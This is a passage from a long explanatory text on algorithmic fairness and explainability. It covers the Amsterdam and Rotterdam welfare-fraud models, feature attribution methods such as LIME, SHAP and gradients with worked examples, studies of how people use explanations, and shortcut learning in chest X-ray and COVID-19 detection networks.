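| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not need investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
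| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch applicants on the first three measures but better on the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. Given this difference, no adjustment can make every measure equal unless the model makes no wrong flags. If it wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group, it would flag a larger share of blameless non-Dutch applicants than of blameless Dutch ones, because a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group is blameless. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

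Its data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved it. A mistake on a heavily weighted case counts more in training, so the tables changed. Before the reweighting, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality. Afterwards, the difference nearly disappeared, but the disparity grew for parents, a group the city had not examined.

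The city also tested its caseworkers, which authorities rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In internal tests, the reweighted model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

### The pilot and its end

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 live applications from June to August 2023. The City of Amsterdam stated in the national Algorithm Register that an employee would check the model's labels. The model was supposed to send fewer people to investigators and choose them better. It flagged more people, and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

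In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias it had measured.

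The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population. The city could have raised the cut-off.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. Each input carried the same points as in the successful test, so the change cannot come from the tables alone. The mix of applicants may have differed, or the investigators may have judged them differently. Part of the gap may also be chance, because 1,600 applications produce few wrong flags in each group.

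Smart Check was easy to understand, but outsiders could not get the evidence needed to explain its failure, because the GDPR barred Amsterdam from sharing real applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how reporters sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned only totals. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

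### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) makes the best-known case for interpretable models. She argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box in every case, because one that did could replace it. The explanation will therefore sometimes mislead people who rely on it. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its calculation is the explanation.

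Rudin also rejected the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. For data in tables with meaningful columns, she wrote, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the inputs carefully. She expected this on theoretical grounds, because when many different models fit the same data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She proposed that nobody use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well.

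The two Dutch models support the part of her argument about explanation. The reporters needed the model file and thousands of altered records to learn how gender affected scores in Rotterdam, and they got only averages. If gender had been an input to a model like Smart Check, but one without tables for pairs of inputs, they could have read its exact effect on every applicant's score from one table.

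The two cases are much weaker evidence about accuracy. Rotterdam's 315 inputs and 500 trees certainly gave the city little accuracy. Its own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better at predicting fraud than random selection, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called it "essentially random guessing". But comparing the two cities' results is not a fair test, because Rotterdam scored existing recipients and Amsterdam scored new applicants, with different data and different definitions of a problem case. A fair test would train both types of model on the same records and compare them on cases held back from training. The reporters could not do this with the Rotterdam records because the outcomes were missing.

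Smart Check's failure in live use doesn't show that making the model readable reduced its accuracy, since the same model had outperformed the caseworkers in internal tests. A 500-tree ensemble trained on the same 3,400 cases would also have been affected by the difference between past investigations and ordinary applications.

The reoffending data offer a better comparison, because a rule list with three conditions performed nearly as well as COMPAS and as well as random forests on the same defendants. Rudin's claim is likely to hold for welfare records, which have the same form. It does not automatically apply to images, where a single pixel has no meaning on its own. Her proposal also does not cover cases where a black box is measurably better. Someone then has to decide how many additional correct decisions would justify leaving people without a reason they can check.

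### When a known rule is not a reason

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), distinguished two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous and interconnected for a person to understand. It is nonintuitive if a person can understand the rule but cannot see why it should bear on the decision. An interpretable model solves the first problem but may not solve the second. An applicant could learn from Smart Check's table for addresses exactly how much a third address raised her risk score, but not why a third address should make anyone suspicious.

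A rule can also look sensible but have unfair effects. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) gives the example of a hand-written rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of unemployment. The rule is easy to understand, but it may disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave.

Some steps in Rotterdam's model were very simple. Caseworkers could write comments about a recipient, and the city's system converted any comment to a 1 and an empty field to a 0. A comment that a recipient showed a desire to achieve results therefore had the same effect on his score as a comment that he showed none. This step is easy to understand, but no caseworker could use it to justify the score to him.

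Selbst and Barocas concluded that people also need to know how and why the designers built a model as they did. This can make a strange rule understandable. Rotterdam says that many breaches occur because recipients must immediately report small changes in their circumstances, through a procedure many of them do not understand. This could explain why poor Dutch was associated with rule breaches in the city's records. But this explanation supports helping people with the forms more than it supports searching their homes.

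Sometimes the information needed to interpret a model's data is also missing. Rotterdam's model used a number for each recipient's spoken language. About half the people in the training data had a 0, and they were over-represented in the high-risk group. When the reporters asked what the 0 meant, the city did not know.

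## One prediction explained by several methods

The public interface to Rotterdam's welfare model could show the conditions behind a person's score, but not how much each had contributed. Feature attribution methods assign a number to each input's contribution for models that nobody can read directly. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six of these methods to the same predictions and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most and whether those inputs raised or lowered the prediction.

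One of the six methods is LIME, another is a way of computing Shapley values, and the other four use gradients.

### LIME, Shapley values and gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one case. A computer makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by resetting some inputs to a neutral value, and runs the model f on each copy z. It then fits a points score g to the results by minimising

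Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))²

where π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the real case. The points that g gives to each input are the explanation. LIME requires permission to run the model many times, but not to look inside it.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a baseline, a reference case such as an average applicant. One starts from the baseline and changes the inputs to the applicant's values one after another, noting how far the score moves each time. The size of a step can depend on the order, as it did when the Rotterdam reporters turned a typical man into "Sara". The Shapley value φᵢ of input i is therefore the average of its steps over all possible orders:

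φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are n inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied the idea to machine learning under the name SHAP. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates their main result, that only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The values, together with a constant, add up to the model's output. A missing input gets a value of zero. If the model changes so that an input's contribution stays the same or increases, that input's value does not fall.

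This uniqueness holds only for a given v, and the result leaves the choice of v open. An analyst can fill in the missing inputs from one reference person, from the average of many people, or only from people who resemble the applicant in the other inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that this choice substantially affects the attributions.

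Shapley values also require a lot of computation. Seven inputs have 128 possible sets, and 20 have over a million, so analysts usually work from a sample of sets. For decision trees, the TreeSHAP method computes exact values quickly by using the paths through the trees, but only for a particular choice of v. Anyone with Rotterdam's model file and a recipient's record could use TreeSHAP to compute a Shapley value for each of the 315 inputs.

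The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input. It shows how fast the score would change if one input rose slightly, and computing it normally requires the weights. Krishna and colleagues tested the plain gradient and three variants:

- Gradient×Input multiplies each slope by the value of the input.
- SmoothGrad averages the slopes over many slightly disturbed copies of the case.
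- Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the case, then multiplies each average by the distance the input has moved.

### One applicant, three sets of numbers

The small network from the council example gives a score of 1 when an applicant's statement and the population register disagree, and 0 when they agree. If an applicant states that she lives alone and the register lists one resident, her inputs are (1,1) and her score is 0. The baseline is (0,0), which also scores 0.

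The Shapley values average over only two orders of change. Changing the statement first raises the score from 0 to 1, while changing it after the register lowers the score from 1 to 0. The average of +1 and −1 is 0, so the statement gets a Shapley value of 0, and the register gets 0 in the same way.

At (1,1) the network reduces to 2 − x1 − x2, so the gradient is −1 for each input.

LIME's answer depends on π. Let the altered copies be the four corners of the table, give the applicant's own case a weight of 1, and multiply the weight by a number q for each input that differs. The corners then have weights 1, q, q and q², and the best-fitting points score gives each input

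−(1 − q)/(1 + q)

If distant copies count as much as near ones (q = 1), LIME gives 0. It gives −0.33 with q = 0.5 and −0.82 with q = 0.1, and approaches −1 as q approaches zero. LIME can therefore match the Shapley values, the gradient or anything in between, depending on a setting the applicant never sees.

| Method | Statement | Register | Question the numbers answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0 | 0 | How should we divide the difference between her score and the baseline score? |
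| Gradient | −1 | −1 | How fast would the score change if this input rose slightly? |
| LIME | 0 to −1 | 0 to −1 | Which points score best imitates the network near her case, for a chosen meaning of "near"? |

Every row is correct but can mislead. The Shapley values average away the interaction between the records, so they don't show that changing either record alone would have led to a flag. The gradient does show this, but it also suggests that changing both records to 0 would raise the score by 2, when the score would stay at 0. The score is 0 simply because the records agree, and no pair of numbers conveys that.

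The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is an applicant at (1,0), who states that she lives alone while the register lists more residents, the Shapley values become 0 for the statement and −1 for the register. The network and the woman have not changed, but the register now seems to account for the whole result.

### Measuring the disagreement

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. All but one said the raw numbers were not comparable across methods, because a LIME weight and a Shapley value measure different things. They looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result.

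The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Four of them compare the top k inputs of two explanations. Take k = 4 and two invented explanations of a high risk score:

| Rank | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age (−) | Age (−) |
| 2 | Prior crimes (+) | Prior crimes (−) |
| 3 | Length of jail stay (+) | Sex (+) |
| 4 | Sex (+) | Race (+) |

Three of the four inputs appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Age and prior crimes have the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 0.5. Age and sex have the same sign in both, so sign agreement is also 0.5. Only age matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. The other two measures compare the order of a wider selection of inputs. One is a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The other is the share of pairs that both explanations put in the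 same order.

The tests used four datasets. The first described 4,937 defendants with seven inputs each, and the models had to predict whether COMPAS had rated each defendant high or low risk. The second described 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs each. For both, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a gradient boosting model. For the other two datasets, they trained a network to sort news sentences into four topics and used an existing network that recognises objects in photographs. They used large samples for LIME and the other methods that depend on sampling, and checked that even larger samples would barely change the explanations. Chance in the sampling is therefore unlikely to account for the conflicts.

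For the neural network that predicted COMPAS ratings, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that an input near the top of one list was often near the bottom of the other. Feature agreement on the top five inputs looked better, but this means little because there were only seven inputs. Two random selections of five from seven share at least three inputs and about 3.6 on average, which already gives a score of 0.71.

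The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which had more inputs, and most on the news sentences, where rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP in the study, divided each picture into patches and ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods ranked single pixels, and the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, about what one would expect from two random orders.

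### Conflicting rankings can both be right

The researchers suspect that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods arrive at "differently false explanations". This may explain some of the disagreement, but the methods also disagreed about logistic regressions, which calculate a weighted sum and leave almost nothing to approximate.

Take the loan score 3·x1 + 2·x2, where x1 records a missed payment and x2 another loan. An applicant has missed no payments but has another loan, so her score is 2. The gradient is 3 for the missed payment and 2 for the loan. Gradient×Input gives 0 and 2, as do the Shapley values with a baseline of (0,0). These opposite rankings are both correct, because a missed payment would count against her more than the other loan does, but her current score comes entirely from that loan.

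This probably also explains why, in the COMPAS tests, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to an input. The second pair estimates how much the input contributed, by multiplying gradients by the input's value or its distance from the baseline.

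Disagreement is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, and agreement does not prove that it is faithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more, with the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting. This could spare analysts some confusion, but two methods can give the same number and both miss an interaction. For the council's network at (1,1), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give 0 and 0. Integrated Gradients does so because the slope is +1 along the first half of the line from the baseline and −1 along the second, so the two halves cancel out.

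A direct test of faithfulness is to reset the supposedly important inputs and check whether the output changes. Even then, the result depends on which inputs are reset. Resetting one of the applicant's two records moves her score from 0 to 1, while resetting both leaves it at 0.

### How practitioners choose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, to compare pairs of explanations for the network that predicted COMPAS ratings. Participants saw some disagreement in 96 per cent of their comparisons. The researchers had picked the examples to cover various levels of agreement, so this figure does not measure how common disagreement is. Participants chose to trust KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements in which it appeared and Gradient×Input in 7 per cent.

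About a third of the participants' reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third were based on intuition, and 23 per cent on the view that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Intuition is a poor basis for judging an explanation, because people who accept an explanation only when it confirms their expectations cannot learn from it about a reason they did not expect. One participant noticed that Gradient×Input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. Another could as easily have rejected the same explanation because it looked wrong.

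Fourteen participants said they ran into such conflicts in their own work. Seven had a personal rule of thumb, five had no method for resolving them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's much-repeated figure, that 86 per cent of responses showed arbitrary rules or no answer, appears to be based on twelve of these fourteen people. It plausibly describes the profession in 2022, but the sample is small.

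As with counterfactuals, a lender can pick whichever explanation is easiest to defend, and owners of models can also make attributions misleading on purpose.

### A proof that some attributions cannot settle a simple question

A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower her score. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that several popular methods can do no better than random guessing on such questions.

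Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the baseline. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich family of models, roughly one that includes models whose output can change direction between the baseline and the case. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

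An example with one input shows why the proof works. Suppose income is measured in units of €10,000, with a baseline of 0, and an applicant has an income of 3. Model A gives 2 points per unit, so she scores 6. Model B gives 4 points per unit up to an income of 2 and subtracts 2 points for each unit above that, so she scores 8 − 2 = 6. Both models score 0 at the baseline, so completeness requires the attribution for income to be 6 in both. But if she earned one unit more, model A would give her 8 points and model B would give her 4.

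Suppose someone sees only the attribution of 6 and answers "a raise would help" with probability p. They are right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p. These success rates add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. The same problem can arise with more inputs if the model adds up a separate function of each one. Because SHAP and Integrated Gradients are linear, they compute each input's attribution from its own function alone, and any of these functions can have such a bend.

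The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but they do not always fail. A points score is linear, so the sign of a Shapley value, read together with the baseline, shows the direction of a feature's effect. A large network may also be nearly linear between the baseline and a particular applicant, but the attribution alone does not show whether it is.

### Attributions for narrower questions

Defenders of attribution usually argue that each method gives a correct answer to some question, and that the mistake is using its numbers to answer another. The gradient distinguishes the two income models, with a slope of 2 for A and −2 for B, but it does not show how far the trend continues. Bilodeau and colleagues add that once an analyst has stated the question exactly, running the model several times can do better than an elaborate attribution method. Finding the score at an income of 4 takes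 one run. The Rotterdam reporters reran the model with everyone's gender changed and compared the scores. A search for a counterfactual explanation also changes the inputs and compares the scores, but for a single person.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey that places methods from SHAP to LIME in one mathematical framework, similarly holds that no method is free of assumptions. Under its checklist, analysts should state the baseline, how they altered the inputs and the other choices behind their numbers. The survey calls an attribution without this information "an underdetermined quantity". These details give a refused applicant's expert something definite to request and recompute, but they don't establish which question the lender should have answered.

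Another reply keeps attribution but gives up assigning one number to each input. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that ordinary attribution can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but proves a positive result for attributions to groups. In the council's network, if the statement alone gets +1, the register alone gets +1 and the pair together gets −2, the numbers add up to her score of 0 and make it clear that the two records cancel out. However, including groups makes the explanation longer, since Rotterdam's 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs, before counting groups of three.

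Correlated inputs cause a further difficulty when models change. Suppose a lender uses two nearly identical inputs, income from a tax return and income from payslips. One trained model may rely mostly on the first and another, equally accurate, mostly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that in such cases no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulations, two correlated inputs with equal effects swapped places about half the time. When their effects differed slightly, they still swapped in 48 per cent of comparisons under one version of SHAP and 34 per cent under another. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say in general which facts drive creditworthiness. It matters less for tracing a particular decision, because the explanation has to match only the model the lender used to make it.

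An attribution also describes the model, not the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that Shapley values, LIME and gradients all assign importance to "suppressor" inputs, which have no statistical connection with what the model predicts. For example, a program can estimate people's body weight by subtracting the weight of their clothes from the reading on a scale. The weight of the clothes may be unrelated to body weight, but it gets a negative attribution because the program subtracts it. This attribution correctly describes the program, but it doesn't show that heavier clothes make people lighter.

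### Do explanations help the people who read them?

An explanation that answers the right question is still useless if its reader cannot do anything with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) separated several things that people often lump together as interpretability. They varied how many inputs a model used and whether participants could see its internals, then measured how well participants could predict the model's output, how closely they followed it, and whether they noticed when it was wrong.

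Participants who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and seeing the internals made people worse at detecting and correcting the model's large mistakes, probably because the extra numbers drew their attention away from the unusual case in front of them. This result concerns simple models with visible workings, not attributions for a black box, so it is a warning to advocates of interpretable models as well. Amsterdam's Smart Check let an official read the points for all 15 inputs, but the official might still have missed an address entered twice.

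Explanations do affect trust. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, among them Marius Claudy, asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release on the study, one group learned how the AI worked, a second learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. The participants answered on seven-point scales:

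| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Claudy suggests that explanations help people understand how AI works and signal that the court respects their need to understand. The reported figures support the claim about respect better, because feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust, while none of the figures measures whether anyone understood the explanation.

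Trust and understanding do not always increase together, and the difference is crucial for tracing. A person who understands a ruling may trust it less because she has found a mistake in it. Whether the fall in the intention to appeal is welcome or harmful depends on whether the rulings were correct, which the participants, who were imagining a case, had little means of judging. A court or company that judged its explanations by the number of complaints could end up preferring the most reassuring ones.

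However, people do not always trust advice blindly. *It seems smart but it acts stupid* describes an experiment in which people estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model. They trusted an accurate model significantly more than an inaccurate one. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust, though they increased it for the accurate model. People who work through a series of cases may be able to judge the quality of the advice, but a defendant usually sees only one ruling.

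What a person needs to understand also depends on what she wants to do. Kolarova and Schmude argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (2025) that someone deciding whether to contest a decision needs to know how the system weighs her data, what its purpose is and how the organisation uses it. Shapley values don't cover the last two. A welfare recipient might learn from them that a third address raised her score, but not whether the score led to a request for bank statements or a home visit.

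A better test of an explanation would be to put a wrong entry in the file and see whether people find it, realise it changed the result and appeal for that reason. Glenn Rodríguez faced this task with his COMPAS form, but evidence from people in his position is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the people whose own cases went through them.

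## Neural networks that read chest X-rays

Researchers who study chest X-ray networks usually have the kind of access that Loomis, Civio and CK had to fight for. They train the networks themselves, so they have the code, the weights and the images, and can rerun any prediction. They have still found it hard to say what a network's output depends on. Pneumonia and COVID-19 detectors responded to signs of where an image came from, and other networks identified patients' race from cues that the researchers could not locate.

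### From pixels to a score

An X-ray enters the network as a grid of brightness values, often 224 by 224, or about 50,000 numbers. A convolutional network moves small grids of weights, called filters, across this image. With a 3 by 3 filter, it multiplies nine neighbouring pixels by the filter's nine weights at each position, adds up the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. A filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right gives zero on an even grey area. Where dark pixels of 20 lie to the left of bright pixels of 90, it gives 3 × (90 − 20) = 210, so it marks the left edges of bright shapes such as bones.

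The results for all positions form a new grid, called a feature map, and the next layer's filters work on these maps. The grids shrink along the way, and DenseNet-121, which most of the studies below use, ends with 1,024 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. In its usual form, the network averages each map, takes a weighted sum of the averages and converts that sum into a probability.

Training sets all the filters, guided only by the diagnosis attached to each image. Using any pattern that correlates with the diagnosis lowers the loss, whether or not the pattern is a sign of disease. A shortcut is a pattern that correlates with the diagnosis in the training images but is unrelated to the disease.

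### Pneumonia scores that depended on the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a pneumonia detector would work outside the hospitals that supplied its training data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

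A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also scored lower on each source separately, with 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images.

The mixture was easier because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2 per cent of the X-rays carried that label, against 1.2 per cent at the NIH. About 91 per cent of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the other images came from the NIH. A rule that ignores the pixels and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, in random order within each group, therefore has an AUC of roughly (0.91 + 0.80)/2, or 0.86. When Zech and colleagues ran such a rule on their test images, it reached 0.861.

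The network did not receive the hospital's name, but it could exploit this difference because the hospital could be identified from the images. A second network, trained to name the source, was right about 99.95 per cent of the NIH images and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai ones. Heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping the corners would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty.

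To test whether the pneumonia detector used this information, the researchers assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. The overall pneumonia rate was 5 per cent in every set, and only the distribution of cases between the two sources changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
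| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training images, but when the rates were unequal, it appeared to do better at those hospitals and did worse in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original fall from 0.931 to 0.815, which could have had other causes. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, because that collection included only 39 images with pneumonia.

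Training and testing in a single hospital would not have solved the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so recognising the department could help a network predict it. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were in inverted colours. The researchers had the images throughout but noticed this only when they looked through them by hand.

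Some shortcuts work in every hospital. Many NIH images labelled as pneumothorax, in which air has leaked into the space around a lung, show the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A network that detects drains would look accurate but could miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

### How a heat map comes about

A saliency map is a feature attribution for images, drawn as a heat map over the picture. The simplest version colours each pixel by the gradient, which is *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*'s starting point in its survey of such methods. In medicine the most common alternative is Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017. It uses the final feature maps instead of the pixels:

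1. Run the image through the network and keep the final feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on.
2. For each map, compute how fast the score for the diagnosis would rise if a cell of the map rose slightly, and average this slope over all the cells. The average is the map's weight, αₖ.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results cell by cell.
4. Replace negative totals with zero and stretch the grid over the X-ray.

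In one formula, the heat map is max(0, Σ αₖ·Aₖ).

In a tiny example network, the three final maps have 2 by 2 cells each. The first map has a 4 in the top left cell, the second a 3 in the bottom right and the third a 1 in the top right, with zeros elsewhere. The network averages each map and weights the averages by 2, 4 and −4, so the score is 2·1 + 4·0.75 − 4·0.25 = 4. Each cell makes up a quarter of its map's average, so the score's slopes for cells in the three maps are 0.5, 1 and −1. Grad-CAM gives the top left cell 0.5·4 = 2 and the bottom right cell 1·3 = 3. The top right cell gets −1·1 = −1, which the last step sets to zero.

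This heat map would show a doctor where the evidence for the diagnosis lies, but not that the top right corner counted against it. It is also coarse, since each cell in a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. A heat map shows only location, so if it highlights a lung, the network may be responding to fluid, to the exposure of the film or to the way a hospital compresses its files.

### Two tests of heat maps

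A heat map can look convincing and have nothing to do with what the network learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check. They made a heat map with a trained network, replaced the weights of its last layer with random numbers, and made the map again. They then randomised the next layer down, and so on until every layer was random. If the heat map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned, because a network with random weights has learned nothing. In a second version, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

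Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed with the weights. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back from the output to the pixels, failed. Its maps still showed crisp outlines of the object in the picture after the network had lost its trained weights, much as an edge detector would, so people who prefer sharp maps would have chosen the wrong method.

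Passing this test is a minimum requirement. A map that changes with the weights may still point to the wrong place.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compares heat maps with radiologists' judgement. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, on a set of test images. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how well people agree. The researchers then turned the heat maps of seven methods into outlines by keeping only the hottest areas. They measured the overlap between two outlines by dividing the area they share by the area that at least one of them covers. They also counted how often the hottest point of a heat map fell inside the radiologists' outline.

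Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was still 26.6 per cent worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent worse. It did worst on lung lesions, which are often small, but outlined two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), better than the radiologists did. The networks detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point lay on the device in only 36 per cent of the images.

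Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a poor match comes from the network or the heat map. If a network uses the chest drain to detect pneumothorax, a faithful heat map highlights the drain, and this comparison counts it as a failure. A heat map that highlights the lung would score well and hide the shortcut. The test therefore measures whether heat maps agree with radiologists, which is useful for a doctor who wants to find the lesion, but not whether they show what the network used.

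### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

Heat maps proved more useful when researchers treated them as suggestions to test on the network. In 2020 many teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with near-perfect accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to examine them. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers trained and audited hundreds of versions to allow for chance differences between training runs.

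Their first dataset took its positive and negative images from separate sources, as was usual. The 408 images in its COVID-19 collection came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while all 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Nearly any difference between the two collections could therefore be used to tell infected people from uninfected people in the dataset. Their second dataset looked less prone to this problem because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, though from different hospitals and periods.

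The networks were almost perfect on new images from the dataset they were trained on. DeGrave and colleagues report that when the networks were tested on the other dataset, AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on one dataset and from 0.992 to 0.76 for those trained on the other. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the networks lost about 60 per cent of their advantage over guessing in the first case and about 47 per cent in the second.

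The researchers then ruled out other reasons for the fall. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on ready-made image features, had the same problem. In the Spanish data, infections were identified from laboratory tests, so some infected people's X-rays might have shown no signs of the disease. But the gap remained when the team counted only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

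Their saliency maps came from a gradient method that compares each image with many uninfected ones. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the image, and the edges of the picture. The team tested the markers by swapping them between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-ray. With the infected patient's marker, the uninfected patient's estimated probability of infection rose from about one in a million to about 50 per cent. The team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had as large an effect, which showed that the result was not an accident. When the team moved the shoulders in an uninfected patient's image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the infected group, the estimate rose from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120.

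These swaps are the best evidence in the study because they show how the output changes when only one thing in the image is altered. The results are limited to the particular images tested. The marker had a large effect, but the network also relied on other features, since the infected patient's image still got a probability of almost 99 per cent with the wrong marker.

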